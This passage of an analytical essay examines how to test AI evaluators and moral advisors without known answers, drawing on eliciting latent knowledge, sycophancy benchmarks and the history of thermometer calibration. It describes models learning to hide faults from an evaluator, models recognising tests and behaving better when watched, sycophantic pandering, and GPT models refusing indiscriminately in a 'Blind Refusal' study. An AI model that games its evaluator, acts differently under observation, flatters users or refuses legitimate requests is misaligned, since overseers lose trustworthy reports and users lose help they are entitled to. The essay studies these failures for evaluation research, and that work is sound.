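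Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers *non-attitudes*. Sometimes people care about the matter but make up a preference on the spot, so the wording can change their answer. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree about which answer is more helpful even if they agree on how informative and comforting each answer is.

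The panel's cases should cause concern because most people have never considered whether to break a promise for one extra unit of good in 1,001, so a member who has to give a verdict may invent one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

If invented answers are random, no evaluator can predict them, and even a good evaluator will have a low agreement score. If they follow a pattern, an evaluator can learn it. Suppose tired annotators tend to prefer whichever response they read first. An evaluator with the same habit will agree with them more often than one that judges the responses on their merits, so the researchers will prefer the biased evaluator.

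In experiments on two existing collections of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was partly systematic. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. An evaluator that perfectly reproduced the original majority's judgements would therefore have disagreed with the majority of the remaining annotators on nearly a fifth of the prompts.

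The standard therefore depends heavily on whose labels the researchers keep. The more consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, since people can be consistently prejudiced or consistently read "helpful" as "informative". Researchers can find unstable answers by repeating questions on another day, rewording them and changing the order of the options. They have to find out separately how annotators understood the question, for instance by asking them.

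### The honest reporter and the human simulator

A problem remains even if the labels are good and careful people have labelled only questions whose answers they know. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, described it in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is what an AI system has worked out but doesn't necessarily report.

The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, but the AI may have worked out what happened. The owners therefore want to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They train it on situations where they are sure of the answer and reward it for being right.

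Two different reporters would get full marks. An honest reporter (the report calls it a "direct translator") puts what the AI has worked out into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the owners can't tell them apart using correctly labelled cases, however many they have. The two differ when the picture is in front of the camera, which is when the owners most need to know what the AI has worked out.

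These reporters resemble the tracker and the mimic, except that the panel's mimic might have no information about what is right, while a human simulator has access to the truth and reports something else. Making the AI more knowledgeable therefore doesn't help by itself. Petrova and Burden cite a finding from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, that honesty doesn't increase with general ability.

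Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 100 training questions and get 5 wrong without noticing. The honest reporter scores 95 and the human simulator scores 100. Training that rewards agreement will then favour the simulator, even if it began with the honest reporter. The report described several remedies, such as favouring simpler reporters, and a way each could fail. Favouring simpler reporters could fail if the AI represents the world very differently from people, because translating its knowledge into human terms might then be more complicated than predicting what people would think.

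The work by Botas and colleagues can detect one kind of simulator, though they designed it to measure pandering. They took 349 claims and had AI models write about 32 prompts on each, from users who seemed to believe the claim, doubt it or have no view. For each claim, they then fitted the line

log-odds of the belief in the response = a + b × log-odds of the belief in the prompt

The score is the average value of b, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. A reporter that only repeats the user's beliefs would score 100, and an honest one would score about 0, because the facts are the same whoever is asking.

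In ordinary conversation, the leading models scored between 1 (Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from 0) and 28 (GLM-5.2). When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on it, they scored between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. The researchers kept only tasks for which a good answer would have to be accurate. All 18 models they tested scored higher on tasks than in conversation. They infer that models given a task silently accept assumptions they would probably dispute in conversation. If so, the models could have corrected the user and didn't, which is a mild form of the problem with the vault.

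A low score shows only that a model isn't simulating the person asking. A model that reports what most people believe, or what its trainers believe, would also score 0, because it would give every user the same answer. Botas and colleagues compared two models by Chinese developers with two by Western developers on 50 claims that are politically sensitive in China. The two groups differed in the direction the researchers had predicted on 38 of the claims, though the average difference was only about 6 percentage points. A model's answers can apparently be unaffected by the user's opinion and still reflect the opinions of the people whose text or ratings it learned from.

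### Training a model against its evaluator

An evaluator's validation may no longer apply once developers train a model on its scores, because training changes the responses the evaluator has to grade. Validated evaluators are tempting to use this way because they are cheap and can grade continuously.

Keough's figures show how. He did not train any models, but suppose a developer used his evaluator's verdicts to train a model whose responses looked like the 73 that people rated. Nine of these were sycophantic, and the evaluator caught six. If training fixes those six and changes nothing else, the results are as follows:

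| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic responses out of 73 | 9 | 3 |
| Number the evaluator catches | 6 | 0 |
| Percent agreement with people | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0 |

The model has improved, but the evaluator can't find any of the remaining faults. Percent agreement stays the same, so a developer who tracked only that would not notice.

Training could also have a worse result, in which the model learns to turn the six responses that the evaluator catches into the kind it misses. All nine would then still be sycophantic, and the evaluator would again flag none. Its clean report is therefore no evidence of which result happened.

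One response that Keough's evaluator passed is an example of the kind it missed. A user wanted to claim 90% of his house as a home office for tax purposes and asked the model to validate his protest. The model offered to validate "the spirit of your protest" and praised the user for exposing a clash between modern work and rigid tax rules. The human raters gave the response the worst possible score for sycophancy, but the evaluator judged only whether the model had carried out the request, and it passed the response because it counted it as a refusal. Across the whole audit, the evaluator passed 1,658 responses that it also scored 3 or higher for sycophancy on a five-point scale. A developer could train on the five-point scores instead, but their correlation with the raters' scores was only 0.23.

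The same thing can happen when people supply the ratings directly. Huang and colleagues note that models trained on human preferences can learn to flatter because users reward it, and they cite OpenAI's account of a 2025 version of GPT-4o that became too sycophantic. Their evaluators also agreed with people least about flattery, so training against those evaluators would be a poor way to remove it.

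Botas and colleagues plan to replace their published claims regularly so that developers can't train on them. They also warn that a model could get a good score by becoming so rigid that it ignored real evidence, or by refusing to help. Huang and colleagues published their opening questions in May 2026 but kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out that September, after the questions were public, had the lowest rates of violations on both the public questions and the secret conversations. This is good evidence that they hadn't merely memorised the public questions. But Claude Opus 4.6 graded both sets, so the secret conversations would not expose a model that had learned to produce faults this evaluator misses.

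A better precaution is to have people label new responses after training, many of them ones that the evaluator passed, since these will include any faults the model has learned to hide from the evaluator. In Keough's sample, 3 of the 67 responses that passed were sycophantic. If that share rises after training, the developer should stop relying on the evaluator. This works only for faults that people can recognise. A model that has learned to say what people would believe will satisfy the new raters as well as the old ones. To catch it, the developer needs cases where someone can find the right answer without relying on the raters' opinion.

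## Testing an advisor against outcomes and known answers

Scientists once had to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature, because the only way to find it was to use a thermometer. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied how they did this in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's course notes on the book, which have the same title, set out his argument.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

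In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker marked thermometers by a private standard, so nobody else could tell what the degrees meant. Makers solved part of this problem with fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, such as ice melting. They marked the liquid's level in melting ice and in boiling water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. But liquids expand differently, so their thermometers agreed at the ends of the scale and disagreed in the middle:

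| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To say which liquid is right, you have to know how its volume changes with temperature, and you can't measure that without a thermometer you already trust. Relying on the theory of heat would also be circular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, because nobody can apply the theory precisely to real objects before choosing a thermometer. The panel has a similar problem, because Ross and the utilitarians agree about trivial appointments and serious accidents, as the thermometers agree at 0 and 100, but disagree about the choice between 1,000 and 1,001 units of good.

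In 1772, Jean-André De Luc published a test of thermometers that used mixtures of hot and cold water. He assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. On his scale, ice melted at 0 and water boiled at 80, so he calculated that equal amounts of water at those temperatures would produce a mixture at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were cooler than De Luc had calculated, and John Dalton's implied that they were warmer. De Luc's ranking of the thermometers was therefore only as reliable as his theory, and the panel's ranking of advisors depends on its view of promises in the same way.

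Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, found a test that assumed much less, little more than that an object has only one temperature at a time. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made of different glass read 360.5 and 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. The test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove one right, because two types could each be consistent and still disagree with each other.

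Chang thinks measurement improves through *epistemic iteration*, in which people use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one. In one of his examples, Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture, but the vessel warmed or cooled it. To prevent this, the vessel had to start at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a guessed temperature, measuring the mixture, then repeating the experiment with the vessel set to that reading.

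Suppose the right answer is 60, the vessel starts at the guessed temperature, and it pulls each reading a fifth of the way towards its starting temperature. If each reading becomes the next guess, a first guess of 50 gives readings of 58, 59.6 and 59.92, and a first guess of 20 gives 52, 58.4 and 59.68. Even a bad first guess has little effect after a few readings, because most of each reading comes from the mixture. If the whole reading came from the vessel, a guess of 50 would produce 50 every time. Similarly, a panel that keeps consulting a mimic of itself gets its own opinion back.

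Philosophers disagree about what successful iteration achieves. Chang judges progress by qualities such as simplicity and the ability to predict new phenomena, because nobody can check directly whether science is getting closer to the truth. Isaac argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that successful measurement gives limited but true knowledge of stable features of the world. Either way, iteration can correct a mistake only if something other than the starting guess affects the result.

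### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that experimental physics has its own circularity, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. Experimenters judge a result by whether it came from a good instrument, and they judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results. His main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravity waves, which six other experiments failed to confirm. Whether Weber or his critics had the better detector depended on whether gravity waves were reaching the earth, which the detectors were supposed to establish. Collins thought scientists settle such disputes by negotiation, influenced by their careers and interests.

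The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can test an instrument on a signal they already understand. A new spectrometer, for example, should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts, Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the data. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could his critics when they used his method of analysis. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals from two detectors, although the data had been recorded four hours apart. Anyone could count these failures against him without first deciding whether gravity waves existed.

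Collins did not accept that a substitute signal gives an independent reason to trust a detector. An injected pulse isn't a gravity wave, and a detector might respond well to one and badly to the other. Franklin's answer is convincing here because Weber's method failed even on the pulses. If it had found them all, Collins's objection would have been stronger.

Scientists also adjust instruments until the results look right, which seems close to what the panel does. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. At first, his apparatus showed charges of every size. He moved two plates further apart, found only whole-number charges, decided that the apparatus now worked, and reported no sign of fractional charges. This was reasonable because earlier experiments had given strong evidence that charges do not come in every size, and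 he would have accepted either whole-number or fractional charges. The panel can likewise reasonably reject an advisor for an answer that both sides know is wrong, but not for siding with the utilitarians.

### What carries over to values

The panel can borrow Regnault's approach and check whether an advisor gives the same verdict on reworded versions of a case. It can also borrow Franklin's and test the advisor on questions of fact and logic with known answers. But it has no known answer about the disputed margin, and nothing like Fahrenheit's mixture to pull a mistaken moral verdict towards the right one. Every test below therefore uses a substitute for the question the panel wants answered, which makes Collins's objection more serious for the panel than it was for physicists. The tests run roughly from the most familiar to the most speculative, and each can still show that an advisor is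 unfit.

### Forecasts and other checkable claims

Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. As Nguyen reports, Goldman thought that novices usually can't assess the evidence, and that skill in debate is an imperfect sign of expertise. He considered past results the most promising guide. Goldman's example is a repairman whose diagnosis is full of jargon. The customer can't judge the diagnosis at the time, but can see later whether the machine works.

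To apply this to a moral advisor, the panel should ask it to predict what a choice will do before anybody makes it. Suppose an employer has promised staff a bonus and is thinking of spending the money on safety equipment instead. The advisor can estimate the probability that at least ten people will resign within a year, that injuries will fall by a quarter, or that most staff will still believe the employer's next promise. Someone records the estimates and scores them once the results are in. Ross's followers and utilitarians can both count resignations, so neither side's values affect the scoring.

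A common score is the average squared difference between the probability the advisor gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An advisor that says 80% ten times and sees eight of the events occur scores 0.16, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel should also compare the advisor with a simple rule. If 90% of such events occur, saying 90% every time would score about 0.09, so an advisor that scored 0.16 on them would be worse than the rule.

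The record has to include every forecast, or the advisor can look good by being vague or by publishing only its successes. A good reputation can't replace that record, and fame may even be associated with worse forecasts because the media cater to popular prejudices, according to a sceptical view that the psychologist Philip Tetlock set out in an article for Project Syndicate. The panel also sees only the results of the choice somebody made. If the employer pays the bonus, nobody finds out how many people would have resigned without it. The panel can reduce this problem by asking for forecasts about many similar employers, some of whom pay the bonus and some who don't.

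A good record shows that the advisor knows how people react to broken promises. The panel needs to know this because those reactions are part of the good and harm a broken promise does. But an advisor could predict the reactions perfectly and still be wrong about whether to break a promise when breaking it produces one more unit of good, with all the reactions counted.

### Fields that depend on one another

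The panel could also try Kitcher's indirect calibration, by which outsiders can, for example, judge particle physics from the fact that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen notes that this gives outsiders a reason to trust the field as a whole, and then a reason to trust its own licences and rankings of its experts. Someone who knows nothing about aeronautical engineering can see that planes rarely crash, infer that the profession's standards are good, and trust an individual engineer who has met them.

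The panel would therefore look for a practice that depends on moral advice and whose success anybody can see. The practice must also be likely to fail if the advice is wrong. A reactor built on false physics probably won't work. But a hospital that follows its ethics committee's advice on when doctors may break confidentiality could cure just as many patients if that advice were wrong, so its cure rate is almost no evidence of whether the committee is right.

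Moral advice often relies on psychology, economics and logic, so an error in one of those fields can expose a flaw in the advice. But success in those fields doesn't support the advice, because they don't rely on it. As Nguyen observed, no other field seems to rely on ethics. The panel could still use indirect calibration to decide whether to trust an advisor's economics, for example if businesses that used the same methods had done well.

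### What happens to people who take the advice

A more direct proposal treats changes in people's lives as *feedback* on the moral advice they followed. Suppose Maria hasn't spoken to her brother since he broke a promise to repay her. An acquaintance advises her to write off the debt and tell him so. She does, and over the next few months they start talking again, she sleeps better and he begins to pay her back. If nothing else important has changed in their lives, this is some evidence that the advice was right. If the acquaintance's advice usually works out when people follow it, the best explanation may be that she knows something about morality. Her neighbours need only elementary moral judgement to see that her advice works out, so they can still learn from her about harder cases.

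An advisor's clients may improve for reasons other than the advice, and these are easy to overlook. People tend to ask for advice when things are going badly, and many of them would recover without it. Suppose 60% of people with a certain kind of trouble are better off six months later whatever they do. Even if the advice had no effect, at least 14 of an advisor's 20 clients would improve about a quarter of the time, so 14 improvements would be weak evidence that the advice works. It would help to compare the clients with people who had similar troubles and followed somebody else's advice.

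The test also has to cover everybody the advice affects. An advisor who helps people cheat their relatives may have many happy clients. If the test includes the relatives, the testers have to decide how much the relatives' losses count against the clients' gains. Even whether one person's life has improved isn't a purely factual question. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova points out that ethical considerations bear on whether a measure of well-being is valid.

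The test's elementary assumptions don't always reintroduce circularity. Ross's followers and utilitarians agree that sleeplessness and family estrangement are bad, so the panel favours neither side by counting them. The test also assumes that right moral advice usually makes lives go better, which is harmless if the aim is to identify an advisor whose suggestions ruin people.

The feedback test favours one side in the promise dispute. If a utilitarian advisor calculates well, and tells people to break a promise whenever this does slightly more good, it will leave them slightly better off than an advisor who follows Ross. The test would rank the utilitarian advisor higher, but only because it measures what utilitarians think matters. A follower of Ross could reply that keeping the promise was right although it did less good. This fits Cholbi's argument that the conditions for being a moral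 expert depend on which moral theory is true. The test can identify advisors who are good at avoiding misery, but it can't show which advisor is right when they disagree about whether anything else matters.

### Planted flaws and hidden answers

The panel can test the advisor on questions with known answers instead of waiting for outcomes. For example, an outsider takes 60 arguments about promises and puts one flaw in each, such as a false statistic, a step that doesn't follow or a word that changes meaning halfway through. The outsider keeps the list of flaws secret from the panel and whoever built the advisor. The advisor then looks for the flaws, and afterwards anyone can compare its answers with the list.

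Human experts can do badly on such a test. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise* quotes a journal editor whose team put eight errors in a paper and sent it to reviewers. A few reviewers commented on four or five, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none.

If the advisor finds all 60 flaws, the panel can say with 95% confidence that it would miss less than about 5% of flaws of the same kind. An advisor with a 5% miss rate would find all 60 with probability 0.95^60, or about 0.046. If the advisor misses one of the 60, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 7.7%.

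This calculation assumes that the panel tested only one advisor. If it tests twenty that each miss 5% of flaws, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 61%. Particle physicists in the 1960s had a similar problem when they looked for new particles by searching graphs for bumps that would rarely occur by chance. They plotted so many graphs each year that some of these bumps were bound to appear by chance, so they started requiring larger ones. A panel testing twenty such advisors would need about 117 flaws per advisor to keep the chance of any perfect score to about 5%.

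An advisor that calls every argument flawed will also find all 60, so the test should include sound arguments. The flaws should be split evenly between arguments for the promise principle and utilitarian arguments against it. If an advisor finds 29 of the 30 flaws in the utilitarian arguments but only 18 of the 30 in the arguments for the principle, it probably favours the panel's side. A panel that shares this preference might not notice it without the list of flaws.

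The panel's members should take the test themselves, because the flaws they miss are the most informative. An advisor that only copies their judgement will miss the same flaws. If the members miss 20 of the 60 flaws and the advisor finds all 20, it isn't merely copying them on questions of logic and fact. With a sample of only 20, though, the upper limit on its miss rate for flaws the members miss is about 14%.

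The outsider can plant only flaws that both sides would recognise once pointed out. The list can't include "This argument gives too little weight to promises", because the utilitarians would deny that this is a flaw. Like the key in Hume's wine cask, the list proves that the advisor can detect certain things, but not that it weighs them correctly.

### Questions that later generations settled

Moral opinion has changed greatly on some questions, so the test could include moral answers too. Researchers could train a language model only on texts written before 1800 and ask it whether people may own slaves. The model couldn't have copied the modern consensus. If it only repeated what most of its sources assumed, it would presumably defend slavery or give a confused answer. If it condemned slavery and gave good reasons, it would have done better than most of the people it learned from.

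The researchers would have to keep out later material, including modern prefaces to old books and misdated scans. They would also have to allow for dissent at the time. Opponents of slavery had published many arguments against it before 1800, so a model could condemn slavery by copying them. It might also predict from their growing support that they would win, which requires no moral judgement.

A mixture of questions would help to rule out the possibility that a model is simply siding with reformers. In the early twentieth century, many reformers supported the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit, which most people now regard as a terrible wrong. A model that always sided with reformers would get slavery right but sterilisation wrong. The researchers should also avoid counting the same success several times. A model that starts from the idea that all people are equal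 may answer ten questions about slavery, voting and marriage correctly because of that one idea.

The main objection is that "settled" means settled according to us. If opinion had moved the other way, people would mark the answers the other way and think their test equally sound. The test therefore gives people who still defend slavery no reason to change their minds. But it doesn't assume an answer to what the panel and its neighbours disagree about, since Ross's followers and utilitarians both condemn slavery. Both can use the wrongness of slavery as a known answer, as they can the case of the trivial appointment.

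The objection is more serious when the present generation is mistaken. Suppose a model trained on texts from before 1800 condemned both slavery and the killing of animals for food. Testers who eat meat would probably mark the first answer right and the second wrong. If they are wrong about meat, they would be penalising the model for a correct answer. And if they train many such models and keep the one that agrees with them most, they are again choosing an advisor for its agreement with them, even though it was trained on nothing they wrote.

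### Whether skill with facts carries over to values

An advisor could pass all these tests and still be wrong about promises. The tests mostly measure its skill with facts and logic, and its answers to moral questions on which everyone in the dispute agrees. The *transfer problem* is whether this skill makes its other moral judgements more reliable.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that humanity could, at least in principle, develop AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. Even AIs that fell short, he thinks, would likely come closer than people do. One plan the essay describes comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best in mathematics,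 science and forecasting, and then trust those AIs on questions nobody can check.

The main argument for transfer is an analogy with people. Natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for correct beliefs about philosophy, but the general intelligence it produced apparently lets us reach some. People also know things they can't directly verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. They know this through habits of thought that work well on questions they can check. Bentham's Bulldog adds that some moral errors come from ordinary biases. For example, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't make that mistake.

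The essay also gives two objections. Careful reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more coherent, so an AI that starts from mistaken values may remain mistaken however well it reasons. The right way to reason about checkable questions may also be wrong for ethics. For example, scientists do well by preferring simple theories that fit the data, so an AI chosen for its success in science might side with utilitarianism because it is simpler than Ross's theory, which has several basic duties instead of one. Ross's followers could fairly ask why simplicity should be a sign of truth in ethics.

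A made-up calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose an untested advisor has a 30% chance of misreading the facts or reasoning badly, in which case its verdict is no better than a coin toss. Otherwise, its verdict depends on its starting values. Suppose also that the tests eliminate errors of fact and reasoning.

| Chance that its starting values give the right answer | Likelihood ratio of its yes before testing | Likelihood ratio after testing |
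|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 | 9 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Tests of fact and logic make a good advisor much more useful, but they add nothing if its values are no better than chance, and they can't show which row of the table applies. Optimists need a reason to think that whatever makes an AI good at checkable questions also gives it better starting values. The analogy with people gives some reason, but it assumes that people have moral knowledge, and a panel that doubts its own moral judgement can't take that for granted.

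Researchers can at least test whether rankings of advisors carry over from one checkable field to another. They could rank twenty advisors on mathematics and forecasting, then see whether the ranking predicts which of them best diagnose patients or find errors in contracts. If such rankings often fail to carry over, researchers have little reason to expect them to hold for ethics. If they usually carry over, ethics might still be an exception, but the panel would have better grounds for hope than a single good score in physics would give.

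Another plan in the essay, which addresses values more directly, is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than their conclusions. The best of those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise philosophy that is better than their own, as Nguyen's challenger case also suggests. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the grades would not distinguish between them.

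The promise dispute looks like a hard case for transfer because Ross designed it to contain no disagreement about facts. Most real moral questions are easier. If the panel disagrees with its neighbours about the employer's bonus, for example, they may expect different numbers of people to resign. An advisor with a good record can settle that factual part of the disagreement, which is sometimes all of it.

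### Checking an advisor that people already trust

An advisor that passed its tests may become less reliable when its developers update it or when people start asking it new kinds of questions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people must keep assessing an AI's reliability even after they have good reason to defer to it. He thinks this matters more for AI than for human experts, because an AI often gives no sign of hesitation or self-doubt when it is wrong. He opposes the view that a superior AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, and treats the verdict as one reason among others. On his account, people should stop deferring, or reconsider, in any of four situations:

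- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The promise principle meets at least the first condition if the panel has tested its advisor only on facts and logic. Lange's rule would still let the panel rely on the advisor to forecast resignations or find flaws in arguments. He thinks few current AI systems meet his standard, though some medical imaging systems come close because they perform a narrow task and clinicians can question odd results.

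The panel could follow his advice by hiding ten new flaws in the advisor's work every month. If the advisor's miss rate rose to 20%, it would miss at least one of the ten with probability 0.89. If the rate stayed at 5%, it would still miss at least one in about 40% of months. A single miss is therefore a reason to test the advisor further that month, not to dismiss it.

These checks assume that the advisor behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that models' written reasoning often showed they had recognised a test. They also found evidence that recognising a test made the models less likely to break rules covertly. An advisor might likewise read more carefully when a document looks like a test, and its perfect score would then be weak evidence of how well it does its everyday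 work.

The panel can look for this by planting similar flaws in documents that look like tests and in ordinary work. Suppose an advisor misses none of 60 flaws in the test-like documents and 9 of 60 in the ordinary ones. The panel should then expect it to miss about 15% in use, whatever its exam score. The true miss rate could be higher, because some of the ordinary documents may also have looked like tests to the advisor.

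## Testing whether an advisor would endorse any values it was selected on

An advisor that passes every test of fact and logic may still approve of the promise principle only because the panel chose an advisor that agreed with its views. The panel can investigate this without settling who is right about promises, by checking what advisors say when people with different values choose them.

### Selecting advisors for a rival principle

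Suppose the panel and its utilitarian neighbours randomly divide a large pool of AI systems between them. The panel picks advisors from its half by their verdicts on some cases about promises. The neighbours judge the same cases by their own principle of breaking a promise whenever that produces more good, and pick advisors from the other half with the same pass mark. An outsider then asks every advisor, in neutral words, whether each of the two principles is right. The table shows three possible results, with made-up figures.

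| Result | Panel's advisors: promise principle | Panel's advisors: utilitarian principle | Neighbours' advisors: promise principle | Neighbours' advisors: utilitarian principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors side with whoever chose them | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Advisors agree to everything | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Many of the neighbours' advisors cross over | 95% | 5% | 60% | 35% |

If advisors side with whichever group chose them, selection explains their endorsements. The two principles conflict, so at least one group chose its advisors for agreeing with a mistake, and those advisors endorsed the mistake 95% of the time. If the other group is right, its advisors endorsed the truth equally often. An endorsement is therefore as likely for a mistaken principle as for a correct one, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. The groups can work this out without knowing which of them is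 right.

Advisors that agree to everything are no more useful, but a panel that asked only about its own principle would never notice.

If many of the neighbours' advisors cross over, something other than selection is affecting their answers. It could be the merits of the promise principle, in which case the result is evidence for it. But it could also be the text they learned from, which was probably similar for both halves of the pool, and most people who write about promises think one should keep them. The groups should therefore ask unselected systems the same questions. If 80% of those endorse the promise principle, the neighbours' selection may have failed to remove an opinion that most of the pool already held. The panel would then know that its own selection didn't produce the opinion, but not whether the opinion is right.

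The comparison also works badly if the groups select too strictly. Suppose the figures are the same as in the earlier worked example, with half the pool being trackers while the other half mimic whoever selects them. Suppose also that exactly one of the two principles is right, and that one of the neighbours' advisors endorses the promise principle.

| Selection cases | Chance of this if the promise principle is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
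|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4.7% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 15% | 4.2% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 3.7% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.15 |

After selection on ten cases, an advisor that crosses over to the promise principle is evidence against the principle. If the principle is right, the neighbours' mistaken verdicts have removed nearly all the trackers, so almost no advisor is left that could cross over. If the principle is wrong, more trackers survive and a few cross over by mistake. Both groups should therefore select on only a few cases for this comparison.

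### Giving one auditor different rules

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) gave one evaluator different versions of the same rules, though they did not select evaluators for rival values. They work at Reddit, where human moderators remove posts that break a community's rules. They argue that agreement with those moderators is a poor measure of an AI moderator, because rules often permit more than one decision. In their method, a second AI model, the auditor, reads the post, the rules and the AI moderator's decision. The auditor must cite a rule, consider whether the rules would also support the opposite decision, and classify the decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

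In a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the AI moderator had an F1 score of only 46% against the human moderators, but the auditor found 92% of the AI's decisions defensible. O'Herlihy and Català offer four channels of evidence, which they call independent, against the objection that the auditor may only be expressing its own preferences.

One is the size of that gap. They reason that an auditor that simply preferred the AI moderator's decisions would have found few of them defensible, whereas this one defended about 80% of the moderator's approvals of posts that people had removed. This seems backwards, because an auditor with that preference would defend most of them, as this one did.

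Another channel, and the only one from outside the auditor, is a comparison with people. For 30 cases, 121 respondents rated how defensible the decisions were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. This channel also relies on agreement with human judgement, but here that is a reasonable basis for trust because the question is how people would read a written rule.

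In the experiment with different versions of the rules, the auditor reviewed 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit three times. It saw only the rules' headings the first time, then headings with short descriptions, then the full text with examples and exceptions.

| Rules the auditor saw | Decisions it found defensible | Decisions whose opposite it also found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
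| Headings and descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text | 98.1% | 7.4% |

The auditor evidently responds to the text of the rules, since nothing else changed. But it found nearly all the decisions defensible every time, so the experiment does not rule out that the auditor approves of almost anything it reviews. A harder test would reverse a rule, such as the community's ban on questions that seek professional advice. If the researchers told the auditor that such questions were welcome, it should stop defending the decisions to remove them.

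The last channel is that the auditor's verdicts vary more between repeated runs on the cases it labels ambiguous. The labels and the variation come from the same model, so they could agree whether or not it interprets the rules correctly.

So the four channels are not independent, because three of them rely on the auditor's own output. A separate test in the paper provides better evidence against the objection. The researchers switched the decision in 123 cases, and a check that combined the auditor's confidence with a search for the cited rule's wording caught 115 of them. An auditor that defended everything would not have helped catch so many. But the check caught only 54 of 77 decisions that came with fabricated justifications. Those it missed mostly cited real rules and stretched them, which is the kind of mistake the panel should fear from a fluent advisor.

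### Changes that should alter a verdict

Reversing a rule tests whether an advisor's verdict changes when it should. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes a study of this kind, called "Blind Refusal", in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He and two colleagues wrote requests from users who wanted help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and in other cases the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule was like, and xAI's Grok helped almost as indiscriminately. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between good rules and bad ones. Lazar attributes the GPT models' behaviour to their training rather than a lack of ability.

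A GPT model's refusal in this study is therefore almost no evidence that the rule deserves respect, just as a mimic's agreement is almost no evidence for the promise principle. However, the test depends on the researchers' judgement about which rules are absurd, while a test of clear logical errors would not require that kind of judgement.

Another of Lazar's experiments requires much less moral judgement. He and his colleagues took statements about good or bad outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, so that each version was clearly more worth choosing than the last. They then had models choose repeatedly between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while one model that had not yet been trained as an assistant scored 10%.

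The panel could use the same method on promises by asking the advisor whether to break one for 1 extra unit of good, then for 10, 100 and 1,000. Ross's followers and utilitarians disagree about when breaking it becomes right, but they agree that a larger gain can't make it less justified. An advisor that recommends breaking the promise for 10 units but keeping it for 100 fails by both standards.

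### Order effects

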